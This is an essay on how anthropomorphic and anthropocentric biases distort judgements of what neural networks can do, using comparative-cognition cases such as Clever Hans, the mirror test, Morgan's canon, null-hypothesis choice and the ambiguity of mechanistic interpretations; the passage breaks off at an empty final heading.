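# Anthropomorphic and Anthropocentric Bias in Interpreting Neural Networks: Lessons from Comparative Cognition

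## What it means to judge a network by human standards

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers, with weighted connections between them. Programmers choose the layout, but training on examples sets the weights (a large language model has billions). Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so people have to interpret the network to learn what it can do and how. They tend to compare it with themselves, which can mislead them in two ways. Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics to a non-human system on insufficient evidence, and it tends to make people credit the system with something it lacks. Anthropocentrism is judging a non-human system by human standards without a justification for applying them, and it tends to make people deny the system something it has. Psychologists who study animals encountered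 both errors long before neural networks existed, and the clearest examples still come from their work.

The classic case of false attribution is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a foot, and many observers believed he could read, add and name the day of the week for a given date. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total. Tests with large blinders showed that he relied on sight, since he was correct 89% of the time when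 he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after posing a problem, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped.

A test that looks sensible can lead to a false denial. In the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced with chimpanzees in 1970, an experimenter puts a mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to touch or remove the mark, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. But an elephant that throws mud over its own back every day might well recognise itself, see the mark and fail the test because it has no motive to remove it. An experimenter who concludes that the elephant can't recognise itself is assuming that it would want the mark off,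 as a person with paint on the forehead would. An animal that lacked the ability would fail in the same way, so someone has to check whether the elephant minds marks at all, for instance by putting one on a leg, where it can see the mark without a mirror.

### Competence and performance

Hans did well on a test without the ability people thought it measured, and the elephant may do badly even though it has the ability. Linguists and psychologists describe this gap as one between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The terms go back to Noam Chomsky, and Firestone (2020) applied them to the study of networks in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

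"Knows" is an awkward word for defining competence because it is disputed whether a network knows anything in the human sense. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) instead defines competence as the capacity to meet a relevant standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how well a system does on a given test. By this definition, we can call a pocket calculator competent at addition without deciding whether it understands numbers.

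Clever Hans showed performance without competence when he scored 98% with the number cards. Firestone's example of competence without performance is infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but may do so because of poor motor control. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they had expected them to fall.

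Making allowances of this kind doesn't always reveal the ability. Chimpanzees' inability to speak might be due to their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since signing didn't require him to speak, his failure considerably strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

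Networks produce cases that are harder to classify than any of these. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, the model was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in ordinary text. Whether GPT-4 seemed able to count therefore depended on which length was tested. The two percentages alone don't show whether the model couldn't count and relied on common numbers, or could count, more or less, but made errors because it was biased toward common numbers. In the second case, the bias would be an auxiliary factor, meaning something outside the ability in question that can still cause failure.

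Another weakness of the definition is that someone has to choose the standard. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, warns that a disagreement about values can look like a disagreement about facts, and suggests watching for the words "real" and "genuine". He gives the example of critics who held that deep networks do not really learn, because real learning requires the learner to prove what it has learnt from formal definitions, as a mathematics student does. By that standard, children don't learn to walk. Critics can still be interested in proofs, but they should say that their claim is about proofs before anyone runs the test.

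### Three levels of description

People who disagree about whether a network "does what we do" are often talking about different levels of description. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers how a physical system carries out those steps, in neurons for an animal and in weights and units for a network.

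Marr used a cash register as his example. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the items are rung up in, and arithmetic captures that expectation. This describes the register at the computational level, without specifying how it adds. Two registers could add by different procedures, or run the same procedure on different hardware, such as brass wheels and silicon.

The mistake about Hans was mostly at the algorithmic level. His admirers saw correctly that he usually stopped at the right number, but they were wrong about the steps that got him there. Behaviour can also give evidence about those steps, if one looks at what the errors were as well as how many there were. In one series that Pfungst printed, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10 when the questioner didn't know the answer, which would be strange errors for an animal that could count and only occasionally slipped.

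### Looking inside a network

Researchers can record every internal value in a network and change any of them, which is mostly impossible with animals. An activation is the value a unit takes while the network processes a particular input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to derive from activations and weights an algorithm that a person can understand.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles. Suppose that some units respond to edges, others respond to right angles, and a final unit detects whether there are four right angles. The presence of a right angle is then a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. A feature is often a direction rather than a single unit. If we treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point, moving the point along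 that direction corresponds to more of the property. The edge units, the angle units, the final unit and the connections between them form a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation.

One way to test whether a network represents a property of its input is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a picture contains a right angle, that layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. If the network stops reporting rectangles when they suppress the right-angle feature, the feature contributed to those reports. A common form of intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from the network's run on one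 input into its run on another.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides mechanistic interpretation into two phases. Researchers first find the smallest part of the network responsible for a behaviour, then assign human-interpretable explanations to its components. The second phase openly uses human vocabulary, which seems harmless as long as the evidence allows only one assignment.

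### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues checked whether it does, on networks small enough for them to go through the candidates exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, a function of two inputs, *A* and *B*, that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. That is the computational level, and there is nothing to dispute about it. At the algorithmic level there are choices. One could compute

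(*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*),

which is "one or the other, and not both", or one could compute

(*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*).

Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to write XOR using formulas up to three operations deep. All of them produce the same outputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

Interventions should distinguish these. Suppose a researcher thinks a unit holds the value of "*A* AND *B*" from the first formula. She runs the network on the input (1, 0), where the correct output is 1, but replaces that unit's activation with its activation from a run on (1, 1). In the formula, "*A* OR *B*" and "*A* AND *B*" are now both 1, so the predicted output is 0. If the network also outputs 0, it agrees with the formula on this intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions on which they agree.

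The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on it and found 159 placements with a perfect score, some for each algorithm. When they instead looked for circuits first and interpreted them afterwards, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced XOR without error. Each circuit could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. They repeated this on many networks, and none had exactly one such reading. The median number of readings rose from 38 in the smallest networks to about 910,000 in the largest, which had only five units per hidden layer.

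Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, and the numbers don't carry over to a language model. Training a network on several tasks at once, which is closer to what language models go through, reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. They suggest that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. That seems fair, but the size of the problem in large models remains unknown. An explanation that lets engineers predict and control a network may be good enough for them, even if a rival explanation would do equally well. It is much less help to someone who wants to know whether the network does the task the way a person does, because answering that question requires choosing between the rivals.

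When the evidence fits several explanations, the interpreter's preferences can determine which one is chosen. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological work on how strongly people prefer a single coherent story, and point out that there is no systematic method for deciding which candidate algorithms to test. In practice, researchers propose a few by hand. An interpreter who naturally thinks of XOR as "one or the other, and not both" will look for an OR and an AND, may well find them with a perfect score, and then has no particular reason to look for another explanation.

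### What makes a judgement biased

Being biased about a network is different from being wrong about it. A judgement is biased when the person making it has no justification and relies on an inclination instead. Such a judgement can still be true by luck. A Berliner who declared in 1904 that Hans couldn't add because horses are stupid was right about the adding. He was still biased, because he had no evidence about this horse and the same reasoning would have led him to deny things that horses can do. Pfungst reached the same conclusion with a justification. An experimenter who carefully excludes every cue she can think of, but misses one, may wrongly credit an animal with an ability without being biased.

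A researcher's inclinations can affect the data as well as the conclusions. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that a person put only inwardly, and he tested this by blocking the sound, for example with ear-muffs. As he had predicted, Hans failed 19 of 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked and none of 28 without. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans answered correctly even with his ears covered, and did equally well when Pfungst didn't put the question inwardly. Pfungst attributed the earlier failures to autosuggestion. Given how the signal worked, a questioner who expected Hans to fail could have caused him to do so.

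How the trials were sorted also mattered. In a series of 108 trials with blinders that were too small, Hans got 24% right in the 25 trials where he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and 72% right in the 39 where nobody could tell whether he had. Von Osten counted such uncertain trials as "not seen". Counted that way, Hans was right in about half of his "unseen" trials and didn't seem to need his eyes.

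The qualifying phrases in the two definitions therefore matter. Attributing a human characteristic to a network is fine if the evidence supports it, and networks may well have some. A human standard is also sometimes appropriate. Researchers who propose a network as a model of human vision should compare it with human vision, although Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that even in such comparisons a human reference point can distort how people read the results. Buckner allows that humans may be the only standard for language with recursive grammar, which is probably unique to humans among animals. His example of an unjustified standard is the assumption that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map of their surroundings, when a bat or a dolphin might build one from echoes.

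According to Buckner, comparative psychologists worked for a long time on methods to prevent false attributions and have only recently addressed false denials. Their best-known rule, Morgan's canon, dates from the 1890s and guards only against false attributions. It forbids explaining an action by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one can explain it.

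## Morgan's canon: what it says and whether it can be justified

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, wanted to make the study of animal minds a rigorous science. When he began, the magazine *Nature* published casual observations of animals every week, as Arnet points out, and many of his contemporaries readily took a clever act as a sign of reason. Morgan's own dog opened a latched gate by lifting the latch with its head. Halina recounts in *Morgan's Canon* (2026) that the dog first did this by accident and that it eventually became a habit. Trial and error can produce such a habit without any understanding of the latch, although a visitor might have thought that the dog knew how latches work.

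Morgan published his rule in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). It says that we may never interpret an action as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". In the 1903 edition he asked whether lower processes could "fairly" account for the activity. He had already used the word "fairly" in an 1892 talk, according to *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry, 2023). He also added a qualification, reprinted in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, that the canon allows a higher interpretation when independent evidence already shows that the animal has the higher processes. If the dog had worked out several unfamiliar bolts at first sight, Morgan could have accepted that it understood the latch too.

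Morgan was not very clear about what he meant by the psychological scale. Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, reports that Morgan divided mental activity into instinct, intelligence and reason, in ascending order. Intelligence works by associative learning, in which an animal links events that occur together, such as a bell and food, or an action and its result, such as lifting a latch and getting out. Curry describes how Morgan applied the scale to a claim by George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's who collected reports of animal intelligence. Romanes thought that dogs have a general idea of "good for eating", apart from any particular food. Morgan replied that a dog only needs to recognise particular things as good to eat. He did not credit dogs with the ability to think about the quality separately because he knew of no independent evidence for it.

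Morgan expected the complaint that his canon would make people overlook the simplest explanation of an animal's behavior, which is often that the animal acts for the reason a person would. He answered that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Many readers have still taken the canon to mean that the simplest explanation is best. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks from 1991 to 2005 presented it as a rule of parsimony, and only three described it more or less accurately.

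### Accepting the lower explanation or suspending judgement

Suppose Morgan had met the dog only after it had learned to open the gate, and had no way to test it. He could have concluded that the dog didn't understand the latch, or only that he couldn't tell. The canon's wording allows either conclusion, and Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, finds that Morgan went back and forth between them. Fitzpatrick calls the strong reading the Conservative Canon and the weak one the Restraining Canon. On the strong reading, a researcher should accept the lowest explanation that fits the data. On the weak reading, she shouldn't accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available, but she doesn't have to accept the lower one either.

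The philosopher Peter Carruthers applied the strong reading in 2008 to the question of whether animals have metacognition, the ability to reason about their own mental states. He argued that simpler kinds of process could explain the experiments that seemed to show it, and concluded, at least provisionally, that animals lack it. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because the sceptic only has to think of a lower explanation, without finding evidence that it is the right one. Fitzpatrick also suspects that many researchers who state the strong reading would not stand by it if an experiment really supported both explanations equally well.

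The weak reading has better support in at least one passage of Morgan's book, which *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* quotes. There he says we are "logically bound not to assume the existence of these higher faculties" until someone has given good reasons. A person can decline to assume that a faculty exists without assuming that it doesn't. But the weak reading also needs a limit on how much evidence researchers can demand. Fitzpatrick criticises those who demand data that nobody could interpret in lower terms, since scientists can almost never exclude every alternative and can usually only make the alternatives implausible.

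Behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning mental states, went further than either reading and treated the canon as a ban on mental explanations of animal behaviour. Morgan's 1903 qualification shows that he did not intend this. It is harder to say whether the strong or the weak reading is justified, and the canon's defenders have offered several arguments.

### Parsimony

Despite Morgan's own warning, people have defended the canon as a special case of Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. The first difficulty, as Heyes notes, is that the razor usually concerns how many things an explanation assumes, whereas the canon concerns what kind. One higher process might replace three lower ones, in which case the razor would favor the higher process and the canon would not.

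Whether lower explanations usually assume less depends on what we count. Suppose that chimpanzees solve a problem which people solve by working out what causes what. If we count the processes in the chimpanzee's head, the best hypothesis is that it uses associative learning alone, because the alternative adds causal reasoning. But if we count evolutionary changes, the best hypothesis may be that chimpanzees reason causally too. A single change in a common ancestor could have given causal reasoning to both species, whereas if chimpanzees solve the problem by a different mechanism, evolution had to produce two mechanisms for similar behaviour. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point in 2005, and both Halina and Fitzpatrick rely on it.

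Simplicity can also be judged by the number of assumptions a hypothesis makes about an animal's past. Associative explanations can require many, because the animal must have had the right experiences in the right order. Another measure is the number of free parameters, which are the numbers a researcher may adjust to make a hypothesis fit the data. Heyes cites another argument by Sober, that a hypothesis attributing beliefs about beliefs to an animal may need fewer free parameters than one attributing only beliefs. To defend the canon by parsimony, one would have to show that it consistently favours one kind of simplicity and that this kind matters more than the others, which nobody seems to have done.

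### Protection against anthropomorphism

The usual argument for the canon is that people too readily attribute human traits to animals, so researchers need a rule to counteract this tendency. The stories about Morgan's contemporaries and Clever Hans give this argument some support.

Morgan can't quite have meant his canon as a rule against anthropomorphism if anthropomorphism means any reasoning from the human case. He thought that psychologists had to start from their own minds, the only ones they knew at first hand, and then reason by analogy to those of animals. Thomas therefore counts the idea that the canon opposed anthropomorphism among the common misrepresentations. But psychologists can still draw these analogies carelessly. If anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics on insufficient evidence, a rule against it is compatible with Morgan's method.

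Fitzpatrick objects that the strong reading is a poor remedy for accepting higher explanations on too little evidence. People can avoid that mistake by staying neutral, and accepting the lower explanation on equally little evidence repeats it. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses the term "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to grant that animals share mental characteristics with us. For much of the twentieth century, for example, many psychologists took it for granted that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. Fitzpatrick attributes this to their fear of anthropomorphism and finds little direct evidence for the assumption.

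Fitzpatrick also thinks the strong reading could prevent discoveries. Karl von Frisch spent decades showing that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees follow the scent on returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would not have found the dance language had he accepted that explanation at the start. This is a guess about one scientist, and even on the strong reading, the canon restricts only which explanation scientists accept, so they can still investigate others. But few people would spend decades on a hypothesis they had agreed to regard as false.

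The weak reading avoids most of this because it doesn't require anyone to accept the scent explanation. But the burden of proof is still unequal, since a researcher who proposes a higher process has to address every lower alternative, while one who proposes a lower process doesn't have to consider higher ones.

### Morgan's evolutionary argument

Morgan himself defended the canon with an argument about how mental faculties evolve. Heyes summarises Sober's 1998 analysis of it. Morgan supposed that each faculty could be stronger or weaker in one species than in another. He inferred that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one, but never a higher one without a lower one. If so, any given species would be more likely to have the lower faculty than the higher one, which seems to favour the canon. Sober rejected the inference because, if each faculty can vary freely, a species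 could lose the lower one and keep the higher.

Sober has since come to a more favourable view. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reject the common opinion that Morgan's argument is fatally flawed. They base the argument on two assumptions they find in his work: an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage.

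The dog at the gate shows how the assumptions could work together. Suppose that associative learning is enough for opening gates. By the first assumption, a dog that could reason would also have associative learning, so reasoning would give it no new advantage in opening gates. By the second assumption, if reasoning evolved, it must have evolved for some other advantage. Seeing the dog open gates therefore gives us no reason to think that it can reason.

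Clatterbuck and Sober say that their main goal is not to defend the canon, or even this argument for it, and the assumptions are open to question. The first assumption looks fairly safe when the lower faculty is associative learning. Heyes reports that researchers have found such learning in every major animal group where they looked, including honeybees, garden snails and flatworms. The second is riskier, because a faculty might spread as a by-product of some other change, such as a larger brain.

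Even if both assumptions are true, they support only a modest conclusion. The dog may need to reason for some other purpose, such as dealing with other dogs, and then it might reason about gates as well. Nor does the first assumption make the lower explanation more probable. Suppose 100 species have associative learning and 90 of them can also reason. Every species that reasons also has the lower faculty, as Morgan required, yet a species picked at random from the 100 probably has both. The argument therefore supports the weak reading much better than the strong one.

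Some modern defenders appeal to numbers of this kind. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that lower processes such as conditioning are known to be widespread, while sophisticated ones are probably rare, so the lower explanation is more likely to be true before anyone runs an experiment. Carruthers says much the same about metacognition. Fitzpatrick accepts that this is sometimes right, and agrees that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition. But for a chimpanzee, whose close relatives are known to have the ability, the same kind of reasoning can favour the higher explanation. A general rule to prefer the lower explanation leaves out evidence about a species' brain, relatives and way of life.

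### Evidence in place of the canon

Fitzpatrick concluded in 2008 that psychologists should replace the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, under which researchers should not endorse one explanation over another if the available evidence gives no reason to prefer it, regardless of which explanation attributes the higher mental process. Evidence includes anything relevant, such as what is known about related species. Sober had already written that "empiricism" was the only protection psychologists needed against the errors that worried Morgan.

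M. R. Karin-D'Arcy, who defended a modernised canon in 2005, anticipated this kind of criticism. She argued that the canon produces better science by making psychologists think harder when they design experiments. Fitzpatrick agrees that they should think harder, but asks why only those who favour higher explanations should have to. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, adds that there is currently no evidence for the benefits Karin-D'Arcy claims. Mercado is hardly more optimistic about Evidentialism, because experiments on animals usually fit several interpretations about equally well, so following the evidence leaves the question open. That is still no reason to choose the lower explanation, which would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

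Curry defends a milder form of the canon and thinks it should make researchers consider other fair interpretations before they settle on one. Curry compares it to a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers set up to look like a cannon, which could make an advancing enemy think twice but couldn't hurt anyone. Halina suggests using the canon only where it has a factual basis. If researchers know that a species is capable of associative learning, they should test that explanation before inferring something more sophisticated.

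Heyes rejects the canon, though she is sometimes mistaken for a defender of it. She defends associative learning, which she calls "a contender, but not the default", and her main example is a 2011 experiment by Horner and colleagues. Six female chimpanzees chose tokens of two colours from a bucket. One colour earned a piece of banana each for the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure, and the other earned a piece for the chooser only. The chimpanzees chose the colour that fed both of them significantly more often, but chose at random when there was no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

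Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. A chimpanzee that had often heard the rustling just before eating might have come to like the sound through Pavlovian conditioning. Feeding the partner produced the sound twice, so the chimpanzees could have preferred the colour that fed the partner without knowing or caring what the partner needed.

Heyes treats this as only a possibility and proposes a control to test it. The partner would be present and the chooser would hear rustling from that side, but could see that the partner neither unwraps nor receives any food. The chimpanzees should still prefer the same colour if they like the sound, but the preference should disappear if they care about the partner. Some evidence already favours the rustling explanation, because Horner and colleagues found no sign that the preference was stronger for relatives, friends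 or partners who had recently returned a favour. Heyes admits that their measure may have been too crude to detect such differences.

### A worked example

Some numbers help to separate what the canon contributes from what the control contributes. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a researcher gives the higher hypothesis, that the chimpanzees care about their partners, a prior probability of 0.3, meaning its probability before the experiment. She gives the rustling hypothesis 0.7 and ignores all other explanations. Both hypotheses predict with probability 0.8 that the chimpanzees will prefer the colour that feeds both, and they do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher hypothesis is now

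(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.3.

Nothing has changed, because both hypotheses predicted the result equally well. Next she runs Heyes's control and the preference disappears. Suppose the higher hypothesis predicted this with probability 0.8 and the rustling hypothesis with only 0.2. The probability of the higher hypothesis becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

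If the preference had persisted, with the two predictions reversed, it would have fallen to about 0.10.

These calculations don't use the canon. It could affect them only through the prior, and anyone who used it that way would have to explain why 0.7 is right for chimpanzees in particular. A colleague who started at 0.5 would reach 0.8 after the same control.

After the first experiment, the researcher should accept the rustling hypothesis under the strong reading, although the data didn't favor it over its rival. She should accept it even if she had started with a probability of 0.6 for the higher hypothesis, which would make the rustling hypothesis the less probable of the two. Under the weak reading she should wait, which is sensible. After the control, though, the rustling hypothesis still has a probability of about 0.37. Someone who insisted on eliminating every lower explanation would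 keep waiting, because further controls could make that probability very small but never zero. Morgan's word "fairly" lets her stop waiting before every lower explanation is eliminated, but to decide whether an interpretation is still fair, she has to weigh the evidence as Fitzpatrick recommends.

The canon may have helped her earlier, if it made her look for a lower explanation and so think of the rustling paper. Karin-D'Arcy and Curry have this benefit in mind. It is real, but a researcher who had started with the rustling hypothesis would have needed a similar push to consider the higher one.

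### What researchers make of the canon

Philosophers who attack the canon make claims about how psychologists use it, but until recently few people had asked the psychologists. For *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) invited 1,001 authors who had recently published in six journals to complete a survey, and 210 did. Respondents read the main sentence of the 1903 version, without Morgan's qualification about independent evidence, and said whether the canon was important for interpreting results. Over 70% agreed that it was, though many added caveats in their comments. The response rate was 21.6%, so the figure may not represent the whole field, and it doesn't show whether respondents follow the strong or the weak reading.

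Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina published a more specific survey of over 200 comparative psychologists in 2025. Halina describes it as a qualitative study, and reports that the answers differed in some respects from what the published literature says about the field. For example, respondents did not appear to think of the canon as drawing a line between associative and cognitive explanations. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, summarises the survey as showing that researchers still respect the canon but are more flexible and less dogmatic about it than in the past. If that is accurate, critics of the strong reading may be attacking a rule that many working scientists no longer follow, although Carruthers shows that some people do use it in their arguments.

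The line between associative and cognitive processes is hard to draw. Heyes offers two differences between the explanations of the chimpanzees' choices. An associative process forms links between representations, while reasoning applies rules to them. The associative account also needs only traces of particular sensations, such as the sound of paper, whereas understanding another animal's needs seems to require something more abstract. But modern theories of associative learning include memory and attention, and treat learning as something that happens in the animal's mind, whether or not its behaviour changes, so it is odd to contrast associative with cognitive. The neuroscientist Randy Gallistel has argued that richer models of information processing explain ordinary conditioning experiments better than traditional associative models.

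People also learn by association, even in complex tasks. Heyes describes an experiment by Behrens and colleagues in which participants chose between a blue and a green option to earn points. Another person gave them advice that was reliable at some times and misleading at others, and they adjusted how much they trusted it in a broadly rational way. Brain scans suggested that they tracked the advice's value by prediction error, the difference between what they expected and what they got, which is the learning mechanism proposed in associative theories. A process can therefore be low on Morgan's scale and still contribute to sophisticated human decisions.

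Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, suggests that the divide arises from how researchers come up with hypotheses. They often start from an analogy with either human psychology or the theory of associative learning. The two accounts of the chimpanzees fit this description well, since one resembles an explanation of human generosity and the other resembles an explanation of Pavlov's dogs. Voudouris considers such analogies a legitimate way to find hypotheses worth pursuing, but thinks it is a mistake to infer from these two common sources of ideas that animals must have two basic kinds of process. On this view, calling a hypothesis "associative" tells a researcher something about where it came from, but not whether it is true.

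## Which explanation should be the default

Researchers who give up Morgan's canon still need a working assumption about what an animal can do, both before an experiment and after an inconclusive one. Comparative psychologists have often assumed that the animal lacks the human-like ability in question. Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, links this habit to the belief that crediting an animal with too much ability is a more fundamental error than crediting it with too little.

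De Waal starts from the opposite assumption. Scotto quotes him as saying that "the default assumption is continuity" between humans and other species, and Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, quotes his reason, which is that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. Suppose a chimpanzee puts an arm around another that has just lost a fight. A person who did this would probably be offering comfort. For de Waal, comfort is also the simplest explanation of the chimpanzee's behavior, and anyone who thinks the motives differ should say how. Ruling out comfort in advance would be anthropodenial, but a psychologist who tests that explanation and finds that the chimpanzee hugs a cushion just as readily has good reason to reject it.

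In *What are Animals?*, Wynne defends the older caution. Wynne argues that even the reformed kinds of anthropomorphism that de Waal and others propose have no place in an objective science, because they appeal to mental states, which nobody can study objectively. Wynne also argues that everyday psychological words explain nothing. Saying that the chimpanzee was "consoling" the loser names the behaviour but doesn't explain what produces it.

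This is a good objection to offering the word alone as an explanation, though it applies equally to "conditioned" if nobody says what the conditioning was. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* distinguishes several senses of "anthropomorphism", including a bias towards projecting human qualities onto animals and a method of projecting them to generate hypotheses. De Waal can accept Wynne's objection and still use the method, since the idea of comfort suggests things to check, such as whether the loser calms down. Wynne's caution does not support denial as the default either. Wynne cites the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who wrote in 1951 that "it is idle either to claim or to deny" subjective phenomena in animals.

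Both defaults also take humans as the point of comparison. Scotto asks why specialists don't wonder about the uniqueness of the jaguar or the condor, and recommends comparing many species with one another. In a related proposal from 2010, de Waal and Ferrari recommend looking for the basic components of an ability, which different species may combine in different ways, before asking whether a species has the whole ability. For example, a chimpanzee might notice distress and approach whoever shows it without knowing what would help, so a yes-or-no answer to whether it consoles others would describe it poorly.

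### Why denial is not a neutral starting point

Denying that an animal has a property can look like the scientific choice because of how psychologists use statistics. They begin with a null hypothesis and keep it unless the data would be very improbable if it were true. Andrews and Huss observe in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that researchers' null hypothesis is generally that the animal lacks the property. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive (Type I error), and keeping a false one is a false negative (Type II error).

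Suppose a researcher hides food under one of two cups and points to the baited cup to test whether a dog uses the gesture. Her null hypothesis is that the dog chooses at random. She runs ten trials and, by the usual convention, rejects the null hypothesis only if random choice would produce a score at least as good less than 5% of the time. A random chooser gets eight or more right 5.5% of the time, so the dog needs at least nine. But a dog that does use the gesture, and chooses correctly 70% of the time, will get nine or more right in only about 15% of such experiments. In the other 85%, the researcher will fail to reject a false null hypothesis.

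She could also have started from the opposite assumption, that the dog chooses correctly at least 70% of the time, and rejected it if the dog got four or fewer right. With a score from five to eight, she could not reject either assumption, so she would keep whichever one she started with. With fifty trials, the dog would need 32 correct choices for her to reject the assumption that it chooses at random, and a dog with 70% accuracy would manage that about 86% of the time. More trials therefore make her more likely to learn how the dog chooses, while a different default only changes what she concludes when the results are unclear.

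In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, Andrews and Huss (2014) call the error of wrongly denying an animal a human characteristic "anthropectomy", a word they coined from the Greek for "human" and "cut out". They conclude that researchers are sometimes biased in how they formulate the null hypothesis, or in preferring false negatives to false positives, but that the statistical method, properly used, doesn't cause the bias. They add that a preference for false negatives can't justify a preference for anthropectomy. The dog example shows one reason why. If the null hypothesis is that the dog uses the gesture, wrongly denying that it does is a false positive, so a preference for false negatives would count against the denial. Random choice is a convenient null hypothesis because it predicts exact probabilities, but this isn't evidence that dogs choose randomly.

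Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, use the term "pseudo-null" for a hypothesis that researchers call null because it is simple and then accept until someone refutes it. They argue that a pseudo-null lacks the mathematical and experimental context that justifies special treatment for a real statistical null hypothesis. Heyes's rustling-paper explanation would have been a pseudo-null if she had asked people to accept it for its simplicity, but she treated it as a rival that needed a test.

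### What the two errors cost

Someone might accept all this and still prefer denial because false attribution does more harm. Whether it does depends on what people will do with the answer. Let *p* be the probability that a system has some ability, *A* the cost of acting as if it has the ability when it doesn't, and *D* the cost of acting as if it lacks the ability when it has it. Acting as if it has the ability is the better bet when

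*p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose a vet doesn't know whether an animal can feel pain, and thinks that leaving it in pain would be nine times as bad as wasting a painkiller. She should give the painkiller if *p*, the probability that the animal can feel pain, is above 0.1. A hospital deciding whether to let a language model calculate doses might reasonably treat wrongly trusting the model as nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. It should then use the model only if *p*, here the probability that the model can calculate doses correctly, is above 0.9. If *p* is 0.5 in both cases, the vet should give the painkiller and the hospital shouldn't use the model. Their decisions provide no new evidence about the animal or the model, because how bad each mistake would be affects the threshold without changing *p*.

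With language models, wrongly attributing a capacity and wrongly denying one can both do harm. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, mention the worries that people will trust the models too much or become confused about their moral status. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point to the opposite problem of algorithm aversion, people's tendency to rely on human advisers even when an algorithm is as good or better. Wrongly denying a capacity would also be the more harmful error for someone checking whether a model can do something dangerous.

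### What "lower" could mean in a network

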